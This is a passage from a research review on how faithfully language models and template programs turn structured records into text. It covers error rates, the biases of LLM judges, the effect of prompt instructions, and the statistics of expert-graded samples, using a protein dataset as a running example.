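The smallest model mentioned only things in the table, but fewer than half of its statements were true according to its code. A check for invented names and numbers would have missed nearly all of these errors. The two GPT-OSS models, which OpenAI released in 2025, did much better than the older Llama models. The results leave out tables for which a model failed to produce statements or working code, including 22 of the 100 for GPT-OSS-20B.

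People also checked 2,400 of the statements by hand and disagreed with the code on 211. In 172 of these cases, the code had rejected a true statement, for instance by testing "most" as if it meant "all", or by rejecting an "X or Y" statement because only one part was true. In the other 39, it had accepted a false one, so about 2% of the roughly 1,790 statements it accepted were false. The method is therefore a good filter for publishing, although it discards about 9% of the true statements. It works only for claims that can be checked against the columns. For example, no calculation on a single protein's record can show that its enzyme occurs in "various bacteria".

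### Variety without free writing

A common objection to templates, especially for training data, is that they produce monotonous text. Biologists consulted by Carrami and Sharifzadeh saw variety in GPT-3.5's questions, which is a reason not to rely on a few handwritten ones. But a model can vary the wording without writing the answers.

*ProtStructQA* (Mandiga, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to compute the answers to 382,200 questions about protein structures. For example, the program calculates that two numbered amino acids in one human protein are 16.25 ångströms apart. Each question comes from one of 31 templates, which Claude Opus 4.7 reworded, typically in 29 ways each. The researchers then removed any wording that gave away the answer and made sure that the slots matched those in the original templates.

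In a sample of 3,500 questions, every number used in the calculation appeared in the question, along with at least one expected keyword. This test wouldn't catch a rewording that turned "more than" into "less than". The answers are also true only of structures predicted by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding program, and the real proteins may differ.

Varying the wording of training text can greatly improve a model's accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on template-written biographies of 100,000 fictional people, then on questions about half of them, and tested the models on questions about the other half. Part 3.2 of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gives an accuracy of 9.7% with one biography per person and over 96.6% with five that differed in wording and sentence order. A program produced all of this variety from templates.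 Mixing the questions into training from the start also raised accuracy to over 85%, even with one biography per person.

*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports a smaller benefit. Ten templates per fact worked better than one, but the advantage nearly disappeared in larger models. However, that experiment measured how well models retained facts, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can memorise a fact without being able to use it to answer a question. Developers still build training text entirely from templates. *KARMA* (2026) does this for chains of linked facts, using several wordings for each type of chain and no language model.

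### New kinds of data and repeated mistakes

Each new kind of data needs new templates or code. *Expanding automated gene summaries for Caenorhabditis and parasitic nematode species in WormBase* describes how developers had to build another software module to summarize genes without curated annotations. The module uses results from large-scale experiments and information from related species. Wood and colleagues prefer language models for gene summaries partly because developers can improve them just by changing the instructions. Models that write code reduce this advantage, although someone still has to test the code on the new data.

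A mistake in a template or script is repeated in every text it affects, as probably happened with the wrong unit for protein mass in Pika-DS. But one repeated mistake is easier to fix than thousands of different ones. Warczyński and colleagues had a programmer correct rules that produced unsupported facts, and each correction took three minutes on average.

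## Do instructions keep a model to the data?

A program that fills in templates draws only on the record, but a language model has to be told to stick to it. Giving that instruction takes far less effort than writing templates or checking every sentence, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. In 2024, small open models made errors in most of the texts they wrote from data, even though the prompt stressed accuracy. In 2026, large open models made unsupported claims in fewer than 1% of texts according to one judge, although another judge's figure was several times higher.

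### Training texts that go beyond the data

Before chatbots, developers usually trained a separate model for each data-to-text task, using pairs of data and human-written text. The human text, or *reference*, often contained facts that the data did not. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) examined WikiBio, a dataset that pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies. Three crowdworkers judged each pair in a sample. By majority vote, 62% of the sampled references contained information that a reader could not infer from the table. Ji and colleagues consider this mismatch the main way data causes hallucination.

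One table lists Michael Dahlquist as a drummer born in Seattle. The reference places him in "the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table doesn't mention a band. BLEU, a standard metric, scores a generated text by how many word sequences it shares with the reference. This can favour the wrong text, as two possible outputs show:

| Generated sentence | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
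| Michael Dahlquist was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU prefers the sentence with the false band because its wording is closer to the reference. PARENT, the metric that Dhingra and colleagues proposed, also compares the text with the table, and combines two scores:

- **Precision** measures how much of the generated text is correct. A sequence of one to four words earns 1 if it appears in the reference. Otherwise, in the simplest version, it earns the share of its words that occur in the table. "Grateful Dead" earns 0 and "from Seattle" earns 1/2.
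- **Recall** measures how much the text covers. It equals R₁^(1−λ) × R₂^λ, where R₁ is coverage of the reference, R₂ is coverage of the table's values, and λ sets the balance between them. R₁ gives little or no weight to parts of the reference that the table doesn't support, so a text loses nothing by leaving out "Silkworm".

To test PARENT, crowdworkers compared sentences written by 16 models. They were told to count any information beyond the table as a fault, even if it was true and valuable. PARENT's scores for the models had an average correlation of 0.84 with the workers' preferences, compared with 0.48 for BLEU. PARENT was much less reliable on single sentences, where its scores matched the worker's preference only 60% of the time. The workers also preferred the best models' sentences to the human references, probably because the references often went beyond the table.

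PARENT is less suitable for today's models. It gives full credit for anything in the reference, because Dhingra and colleagues thought a system was very unlikely to produce "Silkworm" without finding it in the table. A language model trained on Wikipedia could easily produce the name from memory, and PARENT would then reward a claim the table doesn't support.

### Error rates since 2024

Chatbot models don't need training pairs for each task, because users can describe the task in a prompt. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) tested how accurately such models write from data. They collected new data from public sources so that the models couldn't have seen matching texts in training. The data covered weather, mobile phones, ice hockey, health statistics and facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge. Three open models, each with 7 billion parameters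 (the numerical weights learned in training), and GPT-3.5 wrote 500 texts each.

Crowdworkers and GPT-4 separately marked the errors. The table shows the share of texts with at least one error of any kind, and the share with at least one claim that the data neither confirmed nor contradicted:

| Model | Any error (crowdworkers / GPT-4) | Claim that the data can't confirm (crowdworkers / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
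| Llama 2 | 86% / 94% | 57% / 45% |
| Mistral | 81% / 93% | 50% / 32% |
| Zephyr | 76% / 89% | 42% / 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% / 76% | 29% / 20% |

The prompt emphasised accuracy and the texts read well, but most of them still contained errors. Crowdworkers and GPT-4 each marked more than a fifth of the words as wrong but agreed on only about 6%, so the total share of errors is more reliable than the marking of individual words.

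These models are now obsolete. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones, using GPT-5.1 as the main judge. The table gives the average number of errors of all kinds per text. The last column is for a small model after extra training, which this section explains later.

| Data | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B, trained |
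|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Ice hockey | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.38 | 0.03 |
| Weather | 0.76 | 2.53 | 6.10 | 4.47 |
| Mobile phones | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.87 |
| Health statistics | 0.53 | 0.99 | 2.11 | 0.36 |

Across the five kinds of data, GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.6 errors per text. In the 2024 experiment, with GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.4 and the open models between 3.6 and 4.1. The two judges may not be equally strict, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. GPT-4.1 still made about one error per phone description.

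*StructText* (Kashyap, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, looked specifically at unsupported claims. It used Qwen2.5-72B to write texts from company accounts and Wikidata tables, and evaluated 71,539 examples from 49 datasets. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the texts from 1 for heavy fabrication to 5 for none. True statements that went beyond the table also counted against a text. The average score was 4.90 for company accounts and 4.55 for Wikidata tables.

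Even averages this close to perfect allow for many flawed texts. If the judge gave only whole numbers, an average of 4.55 means that between 11% and 45% of the texts lost at least one point. For the company accounts, the range is 2.5% to 10%. Kashyap and colleagues have not yet compared the judge with human graders, so the true shares of flawed texts could lie outside these ranges.

In one of their examples, a report on the hotel company Hilton gives its operating income and cash, then adds that these figures "highlight the company's operational efficiency". Neither figure shows whether Hilton is efficient. A grader could easily skip such a mild addition as padding, which is presumably why the prompt for Pika-DS banned embellishment.

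### A strict prompt and data that may be false

Newer models make fewer errors, but they have also memorised more facts, which could make them more likely to override a record that contradicts those facts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts about Czech and Slovak places, people and events, chosen because models are less likely to have memorised them.

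The study started with 1,023 sets of one to nine triples (subject, relation, value) and added two altered versions of most of them. The *counterfactual* version replaced names and values with others of the same type, so a battle might get the date of a different event. The *fictional* version used invented names. Nine open models then produced 102,492 texts from the resulting 2,847 sets, describing each set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany.

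The prompt was at least as strict as the one for Pika-DS. Its instructions were to use only the triples, include all of them, keep every number and date exactly as given, and not "infer, assume, embellish, or generalize". It also lacked the clauses that had required GPT-3.5 to pick out the important facts or classify a reaction, so following it took little knowledge beyond the language itself.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored each text for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and took off points for omissions as well as unsupported claims. The first column of scores covers all four languages:

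| Size | Average for each model | English only | Upper Sorbian only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | gpt-oss-120b 4.96, Qwen3.5 122B 4.90 | 4.97 | 4.85 |
| Medium | Gemma 4 31B 4.94, Qwen3.5 9B 4.84, Llama 4 Scout 4.77, Gemma 4 E4B 4.46 | 4.94 | 4.29 |
| Small | Gemma 4 E2B 4.12, Tiny Aya 3.66, Qwen3 1.7B 3.49 | 4.70 | 1.43 |

The small models' low averages come mainly from Upper Sorbian. The judge gave the lowest score to any text in the wrong language, and the small models often failed to write even one sentence in Upper Sorbian. The averages greatly understate how faithful these models were in English. For a database published only in English, the last column is largely irrelevant.

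Altering the facts made almost no difference to the scores. Kimi scored texts from counterfactual data 0.049 points lower on average than texts from the matching true data, and texts from fictional data 0.030 points lower. Both differences are statistically reliable because the sample is large, but they amount to about 1% of the scale.

The large models wrote almost as faithfully when they suspected that the data were false, so failing to notice the false data probably doesn't explain their faithfulness. In a separate test, Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to label each set of data as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The large models were right just over half the time, and the small ones did little better than chance, which is one in three. The large models' texts averaged 4.92 for sets they labelled as counterfactual and 4.94 for sets they labelled as factual.

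However, a model can recognise a date as implausible without knowing the right one. The danger is probably greatest when it has memorised the right date, and some of the errors fit this pattern. One counterfactual set dated the Battle of White Mountain, a famous battle near Prague, to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, wrote the correct year, 1620. For another set, it rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because Kryl had not yet been born.

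The sentence with 1620 is true but unfaithful to the data. It would help an encyclopaedia reader, but in a scientific database, adding facts from outside the data could restore a well-known value that curators have corrected.

### How the choice of judge changed the result

Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro score the same texts. In DeepSeek's scores, the penalty for counterfactual data was 0.177 points, more than three times the penalty in Kimi's scores. If DeepSeek had been the only judge, they could have concluded that models write less faithfully when the data are counterfactual.

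To choose between the judges, the researchers compared each judge's scores with human scores for a sample of texts. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 if two sets of scores match perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. They revised the judges' instructions using 540 of the texts, then tested the final version on 108 new ones.

| Judge | Agreement on the 540 texts | Agreement on the 108 new texts |
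|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Claude's scores agreed best with the human scores, but it cost too much to run on 102,492 texts, so the researchers used Kimi as the main judge. DeepSeek had looked usable on the first sample, where 81% of its scores were within one point of the human ones. Its agreement fell sharply on the new texts, even though the researchers had used it when revising the instructions.

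Kimi's bias as a judge could account for the whole penalty of 0.049. Compared with the human annotators, Kimi overrated texts from true data by 0.35 points but texts from counterfactual data by only 0.16. The difference, 0.19, is almost four times the penalty. However, the sample contained more difficult texts than the full set, so one number can't simply be subtracted from the other.

This adds to the doubt about Lango and Dušek's test with swapped names, in which Llama 3.3 judged its own texts. A bias like DeepSeek's could explain some of the extra unsupported claims, although a model may also be more likely to add famous facts than obscure Czech and Slovak ones.

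The judges disagreed even more about how often the models made unsupported claims. The ranges in the table cover sets that the writing model had labelled as factual, counterfactual or fictional.

| Size of writing model | Texts with unsupported claims, according to Kimi | According to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6% to 0.7% | 3.2% to 10.7% |
| Medium | 1.3% to 2.4% | 6.9% to 15.2% |
| Small | 3.6% to 12.8% | 13.0% to 15.9% |

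Kimi is the better judge overall, but it was more lenient than human judges, so the true rate for large models may well be above 1%. Kochelka and colleagues warn that both judges' error labels are less stable than their scores. In a dataset the size of Pika-DS, a rate of 0.6% would mean about 1,500 summaries with an unsupported claim, and 3.2% about 8,200.

Human ratings of older systems show a clearer effect. In *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025), several research teams ran their systems on true, counterfactual and fictional triples. Crowdworkers rated from 1 to 7 how well each English text kept to the data without adding anything:

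| System | True | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDFpyrealb (handwritten rules only) | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| SaarLST (rules and Mixtral-8x7B) | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| DipInfo-UniTo (rules and Mistral-7B) | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.43 |
| OSU CompLing (Llama 2 7B) | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |

Only the ratings for the purely rule-based system held steady. This suggests the crowdworkers weren't just marking down strange data, which would have lowered every system's ratings. However, the ratings measure additions only indirectly. The rule-based system scored only about 5.3 on true data, probably because its stiff sentences also affected how people judged its accuracy.

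Ratings from LLM judges fell much less. For OSU CompLing, the human rating fell by 0.63 points between true and fictional data, while the average rating from four LLM judges fell by only 0.16. An LLM judge can therefore understate this effect as well as exaggerate it. Newer models may have improved on those in the older systems, which date from 2023 or earlier, but Kimi may also have missed some of the problem.

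### What one more instruction adds

Kochelka and colleagues then reran all nine models with an extra paragraph in the prompt. In it, they warned that some inputs contradict common knowledge, told the model to treat every triple as authoritative, and ruled out corrections, hedges, refusals and disclaimers. The average score fell by 0.012. Almost half of the texts were identical to the originals, and 89% received the same score.

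Two models' scores moved in opposite directions, which is not visible in the average. Llama 4 Scout's score fell by 0.188, while the small Gemma 4 E2B's rose by 0.121. The largest changes in individual scores reflected formatting in Upper Sorbian rather than facts. Llama 4 Scout's drop is especially disappointing because the extra paragraph was aimed at the kind of correction the model had made to the battle's date.

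The experiment shows only that repeating a strict rule in stronger terms achieves very little. It doesn't show that instructions are useless, because the original prompt already banned additions and the large models, with scores above 4.9, had almost no room to improve.

Researchers can measure the effect of an instruction to keep to the data by giving the same model the same records with and without it. Kasner and Dušek stressed accuracy in the prompt for all their final texts, and Lee and colleagues banned speculation for every protein caption. Their error rates therefore show how often models broke the rule, but not how many additions the rule prevented. Carrami and Sharifzadeh reported results for their final prompt but not for a version without the prohibitions. Researchers have compared prompts with and without a request for accuracy in tests of summaries of scientific papers, but the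 models in those tests worked from long prose instead of database fields.

The missing experiment would compare two prompts, one that bans facts not in the record and one that doesn't. A few hundred records would be enough to detect a large effect, with graders who don't know which prompt produced each text. It would also help to count true and false additions separately, since the ban might remove obvious background facts and leave the confident guesses.

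### Examples and training

Many developers also put a few examples of good descriptions in the prompt, but these can make the text less faithful to the data. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) tested LLaDA, a *diffusion* model with 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, rather than writing from left to right as an ordinary language model does, so it can take later words into account when choosing earlier ones.

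Without examples, LLaDA's BLEU score was 11.3 out of 100, and an entailment model gave its texts an average score of 0.78 for support from the table. With five examples, BLEU rose to 22.0, but the average support score fell to 0.52. BLEU measures how closely the wording matches human references, so BLEU alone would not have shown the drop in support.

Merimi and colleagues don't establish why this happened. Kasner and Dušek saw one possible cause in their early tests, when models copied names from an example into texts about something else. In a manual check of 30 texts per model, 47% of LLaDA's texts were faithful when the prompt had three examples. Extra training on 5,000 tables reduced this to 27%, and the retrained model often replaced one name with another.

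The study also compares LLaDA with two ordinary models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, whose output tended to be completely off topic. This is weak evidence about diffusion as a method, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the version tested has about one seventieth of LLaDA's parameters. A fair comparison would use ordinary models of similar size and age.

Training can work well if the texts match the data closely. Song and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B on almost 40,000 human-written texts from WebNLG, a collection in which each text describes only the facts paired with it. They then used Qwen3-32B to write texts for thousands of new inputs, made by selecting some of a record's fields or altering some of its contents, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on the results.

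With only a prompt, the small model averaged 0.53 uncheckable claims per text. This training lowered the average to 0.05, while training directly on WebNLG raised it to 0.70, so the practice texts had to resemble the data the model would later describe. A check of how much of the data each text covered suggested that the trained model had not simply learned to write less.

This is the reverse of the problem with WikiBio, because a model trained on texts that stay close to the data learns not to add facts. The trained model mostly stopped adding facts, but it still averaged 1.13 contradictions per text, so it had not learned to read the data reliably. Human annotators also agreed much less about uncheckable claims than about incorrect ones, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

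### Which records an instruction can protect

Models tend to contradict long records, while short records leave them more room to add claims. In the 2024 experiment, texts about Wikidata facts averaged about one uncheckable claim and 0.11 contradictions. Texts about the weather data, which were far longer, averaged more than eight errors. GPT-4.1 later averaged 0.12 errors of all kinds per text on Wikidata facts, so additions to short records have become much rarer, at least with a capable model.

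The short protein records in Pika-DS resemble the triples that Kochelka and colleagues used, to which large models rarely added anything. Many values in both are definite, such as a name, a date or a number of amino acids, and the model can copy them.

Instructions work less well when the source values are vague. Qwen3-235B is larger than any of the nine models and had a similar instruction, but it still averaged more than one untraceable claim, usually an invented number, in each of Lee and colleagues' protein captions. In contrast, even DeepSeek, the harsher judge, found unsupported claims in no more than 10.7% of the large models' texts about Czech and Slovak facts. The source text probably explains much of this difference, since a model has nothing to add to a definite value but may replace a vague phrase with a precise one.

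An instruction is therefore a reasonable main safeguard when a large, recent model writes from a short record with clear labels and definite values. Small models also need training or a check, as does any model writing from records that contain free-text comments. When curators have corrected a well-known fact, a program should compare the value in the text with the value in the record, as it could have done with the date of the battle.

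Developers can also improve the record before giving it to the model. Kasner and Dušek found that models guessed the unit when a field had none, for example whether a wind speed was in kilometres per hour or metres per second. The researchers added the units and removed identifiers and timestamps that the models kept mentioning. Both changes take only a few lines of code, but somebody has to check the results.

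## What an expert-graded sample can prove

Experts can't read three million generated sentences, so developers usually have them grade a small sample and treat its error rate as the rate for the whole dataset. How much that rate proves depends equally on how many items the experts graded and on what they were told to count as an error.

### How a grading study is built

Graders can judge single claims, sentences or whole texts. One wrong sentence in a ten-sentence summary gives an error rate of 10% by sentence and 100% by summary, so readers need to know the unit to interpret a rate. *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of how people check summaries of stories, recommends grading by sentence or claim when precision matters.

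The grading categories matter as much as the unit graded. Song and colleagues had graders mark each faulty passage as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting hallucinations, counts an unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model states it as fact, but counts a wrong answer as only an error if the model signals that it is unsure. Under this rule, a model can lower its hallucination rate by hedging more, without getting more answers right.

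Graders also need to know what they may consult. Using only the record, they measure whether the text is faithful to it, but if they may also use their own knowledge or look things up, they measure something closer to whether the text is true.

*Blinding* means hiding from graders who or what wrote a text, because knowing can influence their judgement. The chemists who graded *KnowMol*, a dataset of molecule descriptions, were told in their instruction sheet that GPT-4 had written the text. Song and colleagues' three graders were researchers on the project. A simple remedy is to mix in human-written texts and remove the labels, which also provides a baseline for judging the number of errors in the AI's texts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI-written summaries of patient records and 12 in summaries written by other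 clinicians.

### How far graders agree

With two or more graders, researchers can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when errors are rare, because two graders who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two biologists label 100 statements:

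| | B: supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **A: supported** | 90 | 4 |
| **A: unsupported** | 4 | 2 |

The two biologists agree on 92 of the 100 statements, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.92. Each calls 94 supported and 6 unsupported, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or 0.887. Kappa is therefore 0.033 / 0.113, or about 0.29, which is low. The biologists agree on the easy statements, but they both flagged only two of the ten that at least one of them flagged.

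Carrami and Sharifzadeh had one biochemist grade the finished Pika-DS, so they could not calculate kappa. The biochemist marked 5 of 1,204 statements as incorrect. A second grader who approved all 1,204 without reading them would have agreed with the biochemist 99.6% of the time, but kappa would have been 0.

Kappa can be high when graders have good evidence. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators compared answers with verified ones and reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), annotators judged whether possible errors suggested by a model were real. They agreed on 88% of the 150 examples graded twice, with a kappa of 0.73.

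High agreement between graders doesn't show that they found all the errors. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), crowdworkers found 418 errors in 21 generated stories. They agreed well on the type of each error, with a kappa of 0.79, but that figure leaves out any error that all of them missed.

Similar totals are also weak evidence of agreement. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared two groups of people who had marked errors in the same texts. One group marked 176 errors and the other 154, but they mostly marked different passages. The F1 score for overlap was 0.20 under strict matching and 0.34 under lenient matching.

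### From five errors to a range

The biochemist found 5 errors in 1,204 statements, a rate of 0.42%, but another random sample could easily have contained 3 errors or 8. A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range of true error rates consistent with the result. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook 95% confidence interval for an error rate is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of items. It works badly when errors are rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on small samples in tests of language models, points out that the interval's width shrinks to zero as the observed rate approaches 0 or 1. A sample without errors would therefore seem to prove that the model never makes any.

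The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.00415 and n = 1,204, the formula becomes (0.00575 ± 0.00397) / 1.0032, which gives 0.18% to 0.97%. The textbook formula gives 0.05% to 0.78%, which is too optimistic at both ends.

Pika-DS contains 1.33 million summary sentences and 1.71 million question-answer pairs, or 3.04 million statements in all. Applied to this total, the Wilson interval gives between about 5,400 and 29,000 incorrect statements, with a best estimate of 12,600.

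A user who looks up one protein will care more about the chance that its entry contains an error than about the rate per statement. Each protein has about 12 statements. If each has a 0.415% chance of being incorrect, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is incorrect is 1 − (1 − 0.00415)¹², or 4.9%. That would be roughly 12,500 proteins in the dataset. Across the Wilson interval, the share of proteins with an error ranges from 2% to 11%.

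### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The Wilson formula assumes that the 1,204 statements are independent, but they describe only 100 proteins, and the biochemist graded every statement about each one. If GPT-3.5 misread a field, it could easily make the same mistake in the summary and in an answer, and the second mistake would then add little information.

A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements per protein and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster. If ρ is 0, errors are independent, and if it is 1, the statements about a protein are either all right or all wrong. Carrami and Sharifzadeh don't report how the five errors were spread over the proteins, so ρ is unknown.

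| Clustering (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% interval | Incorrect statements in Pika-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,204 | 0.18% to 0.97% | 5,400 to 29,000 |
| 0.1 | about 570 | 0.13% to 1.4% | 3,800 to 42,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.04% to 4.5% | 1,100 to 136,000 |

The bottom row is an extreme case, but even mild clustering halves the effective sample. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how models play games, and many of its trials shared a prompt and a game. Allowing for this clustering made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide as the Wilson intervals.

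Errors can also cluster because they share a cause. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated generated summaries and gave 35 correctness ratings of 1 or 2, the lowest scores. Of these low ratings, 26 were for cases that at first looked like mistakes in postoperative dates. A sample with few such cases would have made the model look far better.

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the grader. In *STORYSUMM*, one group of workers using one grading method found only two thirds of the errors that the researchers found by combining several methods. If the biochemist missed errors at the same rate, the sample would contain seven or eight errors rather than five.

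The grader's strictness matters even more. A professional curator found false information in three times as many *LitSumm* summaries as either of the next two raters. If a second biochemist had been three times as strict about Pika-DS, the count would have been 15 errors, or 1.2%, which is outside the interval of 0.18% to 0.97%. That interval accounts only for chance variation in which proteins were sampled. Grading more proteins would narrow it but would not make the biochemist's standard any more likely to be right.

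### When graders find no errors

A sample without errors can still come from a set with a substantial error rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that n independent items are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. The *rule of three* approximates this limit as 3/n.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, used a language model to search for existing drugs that might treat Alzheimer's disease. The model labelled the evidence in each of 2,330 research abstracts as positive, neutral or negative, and the prompt restricted it to the text provided. In an audit of 50 randomly chosen labels, human experts agreed with 41. Among these labels, Li and colleagues report "zero instances of fabrication", meaning that the model never labelled a clearly negative or unrelated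 abstract as positive.

By the rule of three, the fabrication rate could still be as high as about 6%, or around 135 of the 2,330 labels. The 82% agreement rate is also uncertain, with a Wilson interval of 69% to 90%.

The audit proves even less than this, because only a positive label can be a fabrication in this sense, and positive labels were rare. The rates that Li and colleagues publish for each drug imply about 84 positive labels, or 3.6% of the total, so a random sample of 50 would contain about two. Even if all 84 were fabricated, roughly one such sample in six would contain none of them. If the sample contained two positive labels and both were correct, up to 78% of the other positive labels could still be wrong.

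Li and colleagues could have answered the question completely by checking all 84 positive labels, which is not much more work than checking 50 random ones. The positive labels also determined which drugs looked promising.

The definition of fabrication leaves out unsupported "negative" labels. Li and colleagues mention that the model sometimes labelled an abstract "negative" when the text named the drug and the disease without stating any relationship between them. Such a label could wrongly count against a useful drug, yet they describe the model's errors as exclusively conservative because it chose "neutral" where experts saw weak positive evidence.

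### Average scores and pass rates

Some developers report an average score or a pass rate instead of counting errors. For *KnowMol*, three chemists rated descriptions of 30 molecules as poor (1), acceptable (2) or excellent (3) on several criteria. The descriptions of molecular structure averaged 2.10 for factual accuracy, the lowest of the published scores.

An average like this can't be turned into an error rate. An average of 2.10 could come from 90% acceptable and 10% excellent grades, or from 45% poor and 55% excellent. *KnowMol* doesn't give the breakdown or report how often the chemists agreed. Its text also describes a different scale, which starts at 0 and adds a "fair" grade.

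Each grade also covers an entire structural description. These descriptions average about 160 words and make many claims about how the parts of the molecule connect. A chemist who finds one wrong connection has to decide whether the whole description is still acceptable, and two chemists could easily decide differently. With only 30 descriptions in the sample, even if all of them had been flawless, up to about 10% of the 100,000 in the dataset could have contained errors.

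The chemists' instructions included a criterion called "Logic and Causality", which covers whether a description correctly explains why a molecule has certain properties. *KnowMol* reports no score for it. A model is most likely to go beyond its source in such explanations, so this may have been the most useful score.

In *Protein as a Second Language for LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to turn Swiss-Prot annotations into 79,926 question-answer pairs. Domain experts reviewed a larger sample, of 500 pairs, and passed 95% of them. The Wilson confidence interval for the failure rate is 3.4% to 7.3%, which would correspond to between about 2,700 and 5,800 pairs in the full dataset.

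This doesn't show that the dataset has twelve times as many errors as Pika-DS. Some of the "pairs" contain as many as nine questions with their answers, so such a pair has more chances to fail. The experts also judged fluency and biological plausibility, as well as fidelity to the source. Chen and colleagues don't report how many experts took part, how often they agreed, or whether a pair had to meet all three criteria to pass.

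Checking for plausibility is a poor way to find unsupported statements, because the statements a model adds are usually plausible. One of Chen and colleagues' prompts required answers "based entirely on the given annotations". Yet in a printed example of this type, the model's answer includes the claim that a protein's disordered region "may contribute to protein flexibility or interaction with other molecules". Unless the annotations mention this, it is a guess. A biologist would probably find it plausible, so a reviewer who gave plausibility a lot of weight could approve it.

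### What experts notice without help

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues studied the graders in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026). They worked with three scientists to sort the errors in 68 generated answers into 20 types. They then recruited ten other experts from a NASA research centre. Each expert chose three of their own papers and asked twelve questions about them. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, answered the questions using passages from the papers.

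The experts described their reactions aloud as they read the answers for the first time, and pointed out anything that seemed wrong. They then went through 34 questions about specific types of error. The table shows how many of the ten experts reported each type at each stage. The last column seems to count mainly experts who had not already reported that type.

| Type of error | Without prompting | With the inventory |
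|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Invented citation or citation details | 1 | 8 |
| Invented page, table or figure number | 1 | 2 |
| Invented measurement or statistic | 1 | 0 |

The experts were very good at noticing when the model had misunderstood their work. But only one noticed an invented citation without prompting, even though the answers were about their own papers. One expert found such an error only because the model got the expert's name wrong. When they used the inventory, eight reported invented citations, although the text of the paper names only five of them.

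This pattern probably applies to database text too. An expert can spot a false claim about a familiar enzyme from memory, but has to look at the record to see that a true claim isn't in it. A biochemist who reads quickly for mistakes will therefore tend to miss true claims that were added, even if the grading scheme has a label for them, unless the instructions require checking each statement against the record's fields.

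The experts saw the inventory only on their second pass through the answers, so rereading may explain some of the improvement. A comparison group that reread the answers without the inventory would have shown how much. Nobody knew how many errors of each type the answers contained, so the count for invented measurements may be low because there were few to find. The 34 questions were tiring, so graders could become careless in a longer study.

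The graders' background also affects what they find. In the first stage, the scientists and a model developer used 49 codes to describe the errors in the 68 answers. They shared 20 codes, while 14 came only from the developer and 15 only from the scientists. The developer noticed problems with extracting information, and the scientists paid more attention to scholarly quality.

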